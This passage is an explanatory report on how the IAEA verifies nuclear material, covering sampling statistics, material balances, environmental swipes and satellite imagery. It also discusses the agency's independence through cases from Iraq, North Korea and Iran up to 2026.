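Next, inspectors check what is there by counting items, reading identification numbers, weighing containers and measuring radiation. Spent fuel at the bottom of a storage pool is too radioactive to handle, but it makes the surrounding water glow blue. Inspectors can tell a real fuel assembly from a dummy by looking at this glow from above through a special viewer.

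The agency needs samples to get the most exact results. Inspectors may not run the plant's equipment, so the operator's staff draw the samples while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors receive duplicates. Inspectors can also arrange for the plant to analyse a standard sample brought by the agency. The agency already knows what is in it, so a wrong result shows that the plant's instruments or methods are unreliable.

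The samples go to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria, or to agency-approved laboratories in member states. Chemists at Seibersdorf can measure a sample's uranium content using just 40 mg of it, and they use mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by weight, to find the proportion of each isotope.

The agency's independent evidence is still incomplete. When inspectors calculate their own balance for a plant, they use the operator's figures for any group of items they have not measured. For the other groups, they estimate the total from the few items they did measure. How much an inspection can establish therefore depends on which items they measure and how many.

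### Choosing which items to measure

Suppose a store holds 200 sealed cans, each declared to contain 2 kg of plutonium. Measuring every can would be slow and expensive, so inspectors choose some at random. To work out how many to choose, they first calculate how many cans a state would have to falsify to remove one significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If the state emptied each can completely, it would need to falsify four.

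The agency's basic formula for the number of items to check is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the store, d is the number that the state must have falsified, and β (beta) is the chance the agency is willing to accept of missing the diversion. If inspectors check n of the N items, they miss any one falsified item with probability 1 − n/N. They miss all d with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

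For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, so n = 200 × (1 − 0.562), which rounds up to 88. The inspectors need to measure 88 of the 200 cans. An exact calculation confirms that a random sample of 88 would include at least one of the four empty cans about 90% of the time.

The agency also works with detection chances of 50% and 20%, which require measuring only 32 and 11 cans in the same store. Raising the chance from 50% to 90% takes nearly three times as many measurements. A lower chance may still deter a state, because being caught could have severe consequences, but the IAEA accepts that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify.

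A careful diverter would not leave cans empty. It could take half a kilogram from each of 16 cans, or 40 grams from every can in the store. This spreads the falsification over more items, so inspectors need to check fewer of them, but they have to measure each one more precisely:

| How the state removes 8 kg | Cans falsified | Cans to check for a 90% chance | What the measurement must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
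| Empties cans completely | 4 | 88 | An empty can |
| Takes a quarter of the contents | 16 | 27 | 25% missing |
| Takes 2% from every can | 200 | 3 | 2% missing |

The agency cannot know which method a state would use to divert material, so it prepares for all of them. It checks many items with a quick instrument, fewer with a more precise one, and a handful with the most precise technique available.

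The formula gives only the chance of picking a falsified item, not the chance of recognising it. If an instrument detects falsified cans only 80% of the time, the chance of detection in the first row falls from 90% to about 82%. Random selection also fails if the operator can move material during the visit, for example by transferring the contents of a measured can into an unmeasured one. The agency uses seals and cameras partly to prevent inspectors from counting the same material twice.

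### Seals and cameras between visits

If inspectors can show that nobody has opened a container since they measured it, the measurement still holds and they can avoid repeating it at the next visit. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent them from opening it. Simple seals have unique markings and can be used only once, and inspectors check them on site or take them back to Vienna. Electronic seals monitor a loop, often of optical fibre, and record each time it opens and closes. Inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, because someone could get in without breaking the seal, for example by cutting through the back of the container.

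Cameras record movements in storage areas and pools, and some detectors take measurements without an inspector present. For example, at reactors that refuel while running, radiation detectors count the bundles of spent fuel as they come out. At research reactors, the agency can measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much power the reactor produced. If the result doesn't match the logs, the operator could have been irradiating extra uranium to make plutonium.

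This equipment sits for months in a building the inspected party controls, so the agency has to be sure the data are genuine. It encrypts and authenticates the data, builds its devices to show signs of tampering, and sometimes has outside experts look for weaknesses. Where the state agrees, instruments send data straight to the agency. The agency also shares some equipment with operators or national authorities, under procedures meant to keep its conclusions independent.

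Seals and cameras save inspectors a great deal of measuring, but INFCIRC/153 treats them as complementary to material accountancy, the measuring and bookkeeping described so far. A broken seal or a blank stretch of video does not show that anyone has taken material, since seals also break by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors have to measure the material again to find out whether any is missing.

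### Material unaccounted for

After a physical inventory, the operator can close the books for the period and compare what should be there with what it has found. The difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 870 kg. According to its records, 150 kg should remain. The operator measures 148.5 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.5 kg.

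Whether 1.5 kg is worrying depends on the kind of plant. In most reactors and fuel stores, the material comes in separate, identifiable items that stay intact, so MUF should be zero. Any other figure is a sign of a problem, though perhaps only a clerical mistake. Plants that handle powders, liquids and gases rarely get zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it. MUF can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have more material than it should.

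The agency therefore compares MUF with its standard deviation, which is how far MUF would typically be from zero through measurement error alone. It usually investigates when MUF is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. A lower threshold would catch smaller losses but would also lead to more investigations of honest plants. The IAEA generally sets the chance of such a false alarm at around 1%.

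A state that removed 8 kg from this plant could try to hide it in two ways. It could keep accurate books and hope that the missing 8 kg, which would appear in the MUF, looked like measurement error. Or it could falsify the closing stock, so that the MUF looked normal but some containers held less than the amount on their labels. The agency checks the size of the MUF to detect the first method, and compares its own measurements with the operator's, item by item, to detect the second. It also recalculates the MUF from its own measurements, which can reveal either method or a mixture of the two.

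Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's technical conclusion for each area must give how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is, so readers can see how large a loss the measurements could have missed.

### Where the measurements are not good enough

At the largest plants, measurement error can amount to a great deal of plutonium. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium from it. The IAEA's reference figure, which dates from the 1970s, is a measurement error of 1% in such a plant's plutonium balance. For a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and calculates its balance once a year, one standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

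If the agency sets its alarm so that a plant with no material removed triggers it 1% of the time, the threshold is about 186 kg. If a state removed 8 kg during the year without falsifying its records, the probability of an alarm would rise only to about 1.3%. The state would have to remove about 290 kg, or 36 significant quantities, before the agency had a 90% chance of detecting the loss from the MUF alone. By the same calculation, an annual balance can reliably reveal the loss of one significant quantity only at plants that handle about 220 kg a year or less.

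Better instruments would help but would not solve the problem. If the error were half as large, one standard deviation would still be 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

One response is to calculate the material balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed, up-to-date figures on its stock, including estimates of material still inside the equipment, and gives the IAEA access to them almost as they come in. If the plant in the example calculated a balance every month, with a 1% error on that month's 667 kg, one standard deviation would be 6.7 kg. The chance of noticing a sudden loss of 8 kg would rise from 1.3% to about 13%. With weekly balances, detection would in theory be close to certain. The gain is smaller in practice because more frequent balances do not reduce the uncertainty about material inside tanks and pipes.

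More frequent balances work best against a sudden theft. A state could take about 150 grams a week, or 8 kg in a year, without the loss standing out in any single balance. To catch this, the agency also adds up the material unaccounted for (MUF) over many periods and looks for a trend.

How well this works depends on the kind of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel out, so twelve monthly errors of 6.7 kg would typically combine to about 23 kg over the year. But if a scale always reads slightly too high, the error is the same every month, and the twelve errors add up to 80 kg again. More measurements with the same scale do not help. The agency therefore watches calibration closely and has plants measure its standard samples, although some unknown bias always remains.

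The other response is to watch the routes in and out of the plant. Inspectors examine the plant's design and check that the building matches it, to learn where plutonium could leave. They can then place seals, cameras and radiation detectors along those routes. Where material is hard to measure, the agency normally uses two such systems, so that a single failure does not leave a gap. The accounts might not show that 8 kg of plutonium was missing, but anyone removing it would still have to get it past a detector.

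This makes a successful diversion much harder, but it also means that the agency's confidence at a large reprocessing plant depends heavily on the surveillance working without interruption and on inspectors having identified every route out of the plant. If a camera fails at a small store, inspectors can remeasure the cans, but at a large plant remeasuring would have the same error of tens of kilograms.

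### What the agency concluded for 2024

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations that hold nuclear material, an average of a little over two per location. Massimo Aparo, who headed the agency's safeguards department, said the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still growing, and that he expected the workload to grow with them.

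According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA reached a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 have an old version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. This version restricts verification so much that the IAEA no longer considers itself able to draw conclusions about those states.

The agency found no sign that any of the 175 states had diverted material under safeguards. Such a finding is stronger evidence for a store of sealed cans, where the agency had a high chance of detecting a diversion, than for a large plant, where a diversion could have gone unnoticed in the accounts.

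The conclusions also differ in scope. A breakdown by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, shows that the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For 92 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Inspectors cannot determine whether a state has an undeclared store by measuring the material in a declared one.

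## How the IAEA looks for material and sites a state did not declare

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A state could accurately declare 200 cans of nuclear material and the contents of each, for example, and still have other material it did not declare. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) treats checking for both correctness and completeness as part of the agency's task, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state, whether or not the state has reported it.

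Random sampling can test only the correctness of what a state has declared, because it starts from a list of items, and nobody has a list of the places where a government might have built a secret plant. Even so, the agency put most of its effort into declared material for its first two decades under the NPT.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In November 1990 they checked the highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors and found no sign that any was missing.

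After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear activities and gave the IAEA much wider search rights than any safeguards agreement did. Iraq's first answers left out its enrichment programme. In June, inspectors following up American intelligence photographed a convoy leaving a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The trucks carried parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons for its first bombs and then abandoned the machines as inefficient, so few people expected to find them in Iraq.

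In July, Iraq admitted to several secret enrichment projects. Some of the work took place at sites the agency had never visited, and some at Tuwaitha, close to buildings that inspectors regularly entered. Scientists there had also separated a few grams of plutonium without reporting it. Routine inspections covered only agreed points where there was declared material, so inspectors had no routine right to enter the buildings nearby.

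The agency did have a stronger right. *International Safeguards* notes that INFCIRC/153 in principle allows special inspections at undeclared sites if the information from the state is inadequate. But the agency needed some reason to think the information was inadequate, and the state's own reports were unlikely to give it one. Before 1991 the agency had never used this right to demand entry to an undeclared site.

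Even with wider search rights, inspectors did not find everything. They had been working in Iraq for four years when Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq revealed only after his defection that it had started a crash project in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel that inspectors had been checking.

### North Korea's plutonium

The agency found evidence inside a declared plant in North Korea that the country's declaration was incomplete. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the country soon declared about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the equipment with cloths.

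A laboratory can work out when someone separated plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the clock starts again from zero. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the number of years since separation is roughly:

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of 0.05 means about one year, 0.10 about two years and 0.15 almost three. Plutonium from a single operation should all give the same date. The North Korean samples gave several dates, which pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

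The isotopes in the plutonium and the waste did not match either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have the same share. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium, waste or both that it had not shown to the inspectors.

The results did not show how much was missing. Hans Blix, who then headed the agency, said it could be grams or kilograms. More waste samples could have narrowed that range, and American satellite photographs pointed to two places at Yongbyon where North Korea seemed to have stored waste. Inspectors had visited one of them in 1992 and seen a single-storey building. Older photographs showed a lower floor, which builders had since buried.

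In February 1993, Blix asked for a special inspection of both sites and showed the photographs to the agency's Board of Governors, the member states that oversee its work. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and accused the agency of acting on American intelligence. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and the board referred the case to the Security Council. The special inspection never took place. In 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor without letting the agency set aside the fuel rods it needed to reconstruct the reactor's history, so inspectors lost another way of checking.

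The complaint about American intelligence was partly fair, because the photographs came from an adversary and an American government laboratory had done some of the analysis. But inspectors had collected the samples themselves in North Korea's plant, and more than one laboratory could measure them. The agency could show that the declaration was wrong without the photographs, which it used to decide where to look next.

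### What the Additional Protocol added

According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American analysis, the agency's staff worked for four years on ways to detect secret programmes before a committee agreed on the Model Additional Protocol. The board approved it in 1997. A state chooses whether to conclude a protocol but must comply once it is in force. According to IAEA figures, 138 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had protocols in force by the end of June 2025.

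A state with a protocol has to declare much more, including a description of each building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, it must also declare fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. This matters because a state can develop centrifuges for years before it puts any uranium in them, and until then the work would not appear in its material accounts. Export reports also help the agency check other countries, since it can ask a buyer where the sensitive equipment is.

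A wider declaration can reveal past undeclared work, as South Korea's did. Its additional protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August the country disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. The amount was tiny, but the enrichment peaked at 77%.

The protocol also lets inspectors go beyond the agreed points of a routine inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* sets out the notice periods, which depend on the place:

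| Place | Notice | Purpose of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site, during an inspection there | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases | To check for undeclared material and activities |
| The same buildings at other times, and uranium mines | 24 hours | To check for undeclared material and activities |
| Declared research laboratories and equipment factories | 24 hours | To resolve a question or inconsistency |
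| Any other location the agency names | 24 hours | To resolve a question or inconsistency by taking environmental samples |

The agency cannot search anywhere at will. If it has a question about the state's declaration, it normally has to give the state a chance to explain before it visits. The state can cover equipment or restrict inspectors' movement to protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons, as long as inspectors can still do what they came for. If the state cannot give access to a location outside its declared sites, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in other ways, such as letting inspectors take samples at an adjacent location.

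Twenty-four hours may be long enough to load documents or small machines onto a truck, but removing every trace of uranium from a building in that time is much harder.

### What a single particle can show

Environmental sampling mostly means wiping a surface with a cotton cloth about 10 cm square. Work with uranium or plutonium releases fine dust, which settles on floors, in ducts and in cracks, and cleaning rarely removes all of it. A grain of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a sensitive mass spectrometer to measure the uranium's enrichment.

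Laboratories measure grains one at a time because mixing them can hide a highly enriched one. Suppose a cloth picks up 999 grains of natural uranium and one grain of the same size with 90% uranium-235. If the laboratory dissolves them all together, it gets an average of about 0.8%, close to natural uranium's 0.7%. Measuring each grain separately would pick out the 90% grain, which is evidence of weapons-grade uranium.

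The agency guards against error and bias in this work. Inspectors take several swipes in the same place, and the agency can keep some in reserve. It sends others to laboratories under code numbers, so the analysts do not know which country they came from. It also mixes in test samples whose contents it knows. In the mid-1990s it opened its own clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, which made it less dependent on member states for this analysis.

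A particle shows that material was present on a surface, but not how it got there. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. The agency obtained samples from Pakistan, where the parts had come from, and most of the particles fitted that explanation. Iran had bought the parts in secret, but the particles did not prove that it had enriched uranium to that level itself.

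Swipes also require an inspector to be in the right building. States without an additional protocol allow environmental sampling where inspectors already have access, but this is of little use for finding a plant the inspectors don't know about.

### Satellite images and open sources

The agency looks for such plants partly with commercial satellite images. It acquired more than 2,800 of them in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Analysts compare the buildings on a site with the plan the state has declared, and look for changes such as new fences, cooling equipment or earth dug from a tunnel. Satellite images can't show what happens inside a building, and a small centrifuge plant can look like a warehouse.

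Commercial satellite images have made the agency less dependent on governments than it was in 1993, when Blix had to borrow American photographs. Some dependence remains, because governments license the satellite companies and can restrict what they collect or sell.

Analysts also read what people publish. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the agency's Open Source Information System, a database that searches the web for nuclear keywords and adds new material twice a day. It collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, tags each one by country and facility, and uses AI to rank them by possible relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries by hand. Each analyst covers a set of countries and may spend five minutes to an hour a day on this.

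Published sources can prompt an investigation. In 2004, the agency found publications by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority that pointed to experiments Egypt had not reported. After inspectors followed up, Egypt acknowledged that it had failed to report some material and activities. This method works best where scientists publish and journalists can ask questions, so the agency learns less from it about the most secretive states.

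### From three streams to one conclusion

Krawec sorts this evidence into three streams: what the state reports, what the agency learns from its own safeguards work, and other relevant information, including open sources and anything one state passes on about another. The agency compares the streams because a contradiction between them may reveal something that no single stream would.

Suppose a state declares that a building on a nuclear site is a machine workshop. A satellite image shows a much larger power supply than a workshop needs, and another country's export report lists a shipment of special vacuum pumps to the same site. Neither fact proves that the declaration is false, but the agency can ask the state for an explanation, check it against the site's records, and visit the building to take swipes. If the state shows that the pumps are for coating lenses, and the swipes contain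 no uranium, the agency has good reason to accept the explanation. If the swipes contain enriched uranium, the agency has to ask how it got there, which is a much more serious question.

At the end of each annual evaluation, the strongest result a state can receive is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws it only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and only after it has found no indication of any of the following:

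- diversion of declared material;
- undeclared production or processing at declared facilities;
- undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere else in the state.

For 2025, 75 states received the broader conclusion, and the agency was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). An unfinished evaluation does not mean the agency suspects the state. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion because the war kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material, although the agency found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

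The wording of the broader conclusion is stronger than the evidence can strictly support. The agency concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" because its search found "no indication" otherwise. How well that result supports the conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden plant. The agency can calculate that chance for a store of cans but not for a whole country, so the conclusion comes without a detection probability or a margin of error.

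Wrongly drawing the broader conclusion could also make later mistakes more likely, because the agency can then adopt what it calls integrated safeguards, which often means fewer inspections of declared material. Fewer inspections are sensible if the state has no secret plant to turn that material into a weapon, but if it does have one, the agency would be relaxing its checks on the material the plant needs.

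### When the evidence comes from other governments

The IAEA has no spies, and its statute leaves member states to judge which information would help it. Information from outside the agency has often been decisive. American and British intelligence exposed Libya's secret centrifuge programme in 2003, after years of inspections had missed it. An Iranian opposition group drew public attention to the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. The agency's own methods have been better at testing leads than at finding unknown sites.

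Governments can also withhold information from the IAEA. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The United States did not give the IAEA its evidence that the building was a reactor until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and built over them. Inspectors could have learned far more if they had known about the building while it was standing, but they still found uranium particles, and the agency later judged it very likely that the building had been a reactor. The IAEA said that, as of 2023, no new information had changed that assessment.

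Governments sometimes give the agency false information. In early 2003, the United States gave it documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared the letterheads, signatures and dates with genuine records. One letter dated 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. On 7 March, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

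The forgeries were crude, and a careful fake might pass such checks. The agency therefore tries to confirm a tip with evidence that does not depend on the tip's source, such as its own samples, a company's purchase records, or images from before the accusation. Suppose each of three independent sources has a 40% chance of revealing a hidden plant. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three repeat what one informant said, the chance is still 40%. Reports from several governments can therefore seem to corroborate each other when they all come from one source, and the agency may not know where each government got its information.

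An accused state can find it hard to reply because it often cannot see the evidence. Governments that give the agency documents often refuse to let it share them, since they could expose an informant or a method of spying. Iran complained that it could not examine the originals of documents about its alleged weapons work, and called them forgeries. The agency considered the information credible overall because it came from many sources and fitted other evidence. An innocent state would reasonably want to see the documents, but a state can also use such a complaint to avoid answering.

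### The dispute over treating states differently

The agency now plans its work for each state as a whole. In this state-level approach, analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared fuel or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate how quickly the state could complete each route, then choose inspections and other checks to cover those routes. A state with a large reprocessing plant and a state with one small research reactor therefore get different plans even if their agreements are identical.

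From 2012, Russia and several other states objected to this in the agency's meetings. They feared that political views of a country would influence how closely the agency examined it, and that intelligence from its rivals could lead to extra inspections. Some also thought it threatened the bargain behind the protocol. They asked what legal limits applied if the agency could search for undeclared activities even in states that had declined the protocol.

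Supporters reply that equal rules did not produce sensible inspections. The older criteria tied inspection effort mainly to the type and amount of declared material, so much of it went to countries such as Japan, Canada and Germany. States can also plan around a standard checklist more easily. On the legal point, the agency relies on its duty under a comprehensive agreement to verify all material. Its board had endorsed checks on completeness as well as correctness before the protocol existed.

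In 2014, the agency answered the critics by listing six factors it may use to distinguish between states, including the type of agreement, the state's nuclear capabilities, the quality of its national accounting system, and how well it cooperates. The agency also promised to assess information from other governments critically, and said that political considerations would play no part.

This narrows the agency's discretion without removing it. Two analysts can agree on how many reactors a country has but may judge its cooperation differently. The plans and most of the evaluations behind them are confidential, partly to protect information that states have supplied, so outsiders cannot compare how the agency treated two similar countries. Russia therefore cannot easily prove its suspicion of bias, and the agency has few ways to disprove it in public.

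## What protects the IAEA's independence and where it gives way

Outsiders cannot read most of the agency's evaluations, so they have to judge its impartiality largely by its rules on who hires the inspectors, who pays for their work and who acts on what they find. The main rules are in the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency, and in INFCIRC/153. These rules protect inspectors fairly well from pressure by any one government, but they help much less when a government refuses to let inspectors in.

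### Staff and money

No state can choose who inspects it. The Board of Governors appoints the IAEA's Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, where every member state has a vote. The Director General then appoints the staff. Article VII of the agency's Statute, which is a treaty, forbids the Director General and staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency. It also commits member states not to try to influence them.

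Under the same article, the agency should recruit from as many countries as it can, provided that competence and integrity come first. Around 2,500 people from more than 100 countries work there. A single government would find it hard to steer a team of mixed nationality, because colleagues from other countries see the same records. But most professional posts last about seven years at most, and many people then return to a ministry or laboratory at home, so they have their later careers to think about. Governments also lend the agency experts and pay their salaries.

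The head of the agency can also have ambitions that depend on the support of member states. In November 2025, Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, for UN Secretary-General. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. Grossi therefore had reason to care what those five governments thought of him while he was reporting on matters they disagreed about, though this does not show that he softened or sharpened any report.

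Member states fund the IAEA's regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, on a scale based mainly on national income. More than a third of the budget goes to safeguards. No state pays a fee for its own inspection. A member that falls two years behind on its contributions normally loses its vote.

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's budget and has used this as leverage. In 1982, the Americans walked out and suspended their payments after the General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. They returned the next year, once the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, Iran's mission in Vienna claims that Washington also threatened the agency's budget to stop it from suspending Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The walkout makes this plausible, but both episodes concerned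 Israel's membership, not what inspectors could report.

Some inspections also depend on voluntary funding. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal and its Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million (44%), and in August 2025 the agency had enough pledged funding to last only until January 2026. Donors can influence which work goes ahead, though they cannot dictate the results.

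### Who may publish

INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and generally forbids it to pass on what it learns in a state. The agency may give specific information to the board and to staff who need it. It may also publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the board and the states concerned agree.

Inspectors therefore cannot publish a damaging report on their own authority, but the inspected state cannot keep it from the board either. The agency's report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, is dated 4 June 2026 and marked for official use only. The board released it six days later. Diplomats often leak such reports to journalists sooner. States would probably hide more from inspectors without some secrecy, but it means that the 35 governments on the board decide what the public may read.

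### The states that judge

Inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the board, and the board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The board has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting.

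This division protects inspectors from having to consider whether their findings might lead to sanctions or war. It also lets anyone with the technical report compare the evidence with the board's verdict. But the board's members are governments with allies and rivals, and they have not always treated violations alike. In November 2004, the board expressed serious concern about South Korea's secret enrichment of uranium but did not find the country in non-compliance. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, nearly two years after the agency reported that Iran had breached its obligations.

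There were good reasons to treat South Korea and Iran differently. South Korea had enriched a tiny amount of uranium and disclosed it, while Iran had hidden a much larger programme for years. But the Statute makes no exception for small breaches or for states that confess, and South Korea was an American ally. The board does not have to give reasons as a court would, so nobody can tell how much the alliance influenced its decision.

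After the board finds a state in non-compliance, it can do little by itself. It can cut off technical assistance or ask for the return of materials supplied through the agency, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. For sanctions, the board has to turn to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. In 2011, the board reported Syria to the council over the suspected reactor at Dair Alzour, and the council took no action.

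### What states can refuse

The agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there. It sends the state the person's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state can object then or later. If the state objects, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the board, but INFCIRC/153 sets no limit on the number of refusals.

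A state can use this right to keep out expert inspectors without blocking any visits. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors, who Grossi said made up about a third of the agency's most experienced core team there. A year later, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi* still listed Iran's barring of uranium-enrichment experts among the unresolved disputes. In DeAngelo's terms, Iran had reduced the chance of discovery without limiting the inspectors' freedom to report.

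States have a real reason to want the right to reject inspectors. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had spied on Iraq under cover of a UN weapons inspection commission, which was separate from the IAEA. A government that suspects an inspector of working for a foreign intelligence service needs some way to keep that person out.

The Additional Protocol is optional too. Brazil, which runs its own enrichment plant, had not signed one by 2025. A state can lawfully end its NPT safeguards agreement only by leaving the treaty, which takes three months' notice. North Korea announced that it would leave rather than accept a special inspection.

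The five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons also hold the vetoes in the Security Council, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most frontier AI developers. The five do not have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each has offered the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, from which the agency selects a few to inspect. The offers mainly served to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put only their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Defenders point out that the five may legally make weapons, so inspecting their power stations would reveal little. Critics reply that the states with the most power to enforce the rules have largely exempted themselves.

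The agency also has to promote nuclear energy. Under its Statute, it must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and in 2024 it organised a summit in Brussels with Belgium to promote nuclear power. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission over a similar dual role. The conflict is milder at the IAEA because a separate department runs the inspections, but the same Director General is responsible for both roles, and evidence of a secret weapons programme would be bad publicity for the industry he promotes. Splitting the agency could lose it the support of some states, because many accepted inspections in return for help with nuclear technology.

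### Iran under the 2015 deal

Iran has tested nearly all of these arrangements. Under its 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz. They could also monitor more closely than under the Additional Protocol alone, and they tracked Iran's supply of uranium ore concentrate and the workshops that made its centrifuge parts.

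The deal also set a time limit on disputes about access. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, it and the agency had 14 days to agree on a solution. A commission of the parties to the deal then had 7 days to decide, and Iran had 3 days to comply. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics thought 24 days gave Iran too much time to clean up a site, though uranium dust is hard to remove completely.

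The agency was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits when Donald Trump pulled the United States out in 2018. According to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, he said the deal did too little to block Iran's path to a bomb, and he restored sanctions. Favourable reports from independent inspectors were not enough to preserve Iran's relief from sanctions.

Iran then began to break the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never brought into force, and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making. Crisis Group quotes an earlier warning from Grossi that the IAEA's confidence in its continuity of knowledge had declined significantly.

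### From a finding to a war

The board's next finding of non-compliance concerned material that Iran had not declared. Inspectors had found uranium traces at several undeclared sites and spent years asking Iran to explain them. On 12 June 2025, the board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully on this since 2019. The board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

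Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

A finding of non-compliance does not authorise anyone to attack, and Israel had planned its operation long before the vote. Days after the attacks began, Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Another attack followed an IAEA report in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, a day after the date on the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The attack also came two days after a round of talks between Iran and the United States, so the timing does not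 show that the report prompted it. Even so, Iran accuses its attackers of hiding behind the inspectors' legal authority, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

In the months between the attacks, the IAEA and Iran had nearly restored inspections. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the damaged ones. On 20 November, the board asked Grossi to report on the location, quantity and enrichment of Iran's uranium, and that same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

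| Period | What inspectors could visit in Iran |
|---|---|
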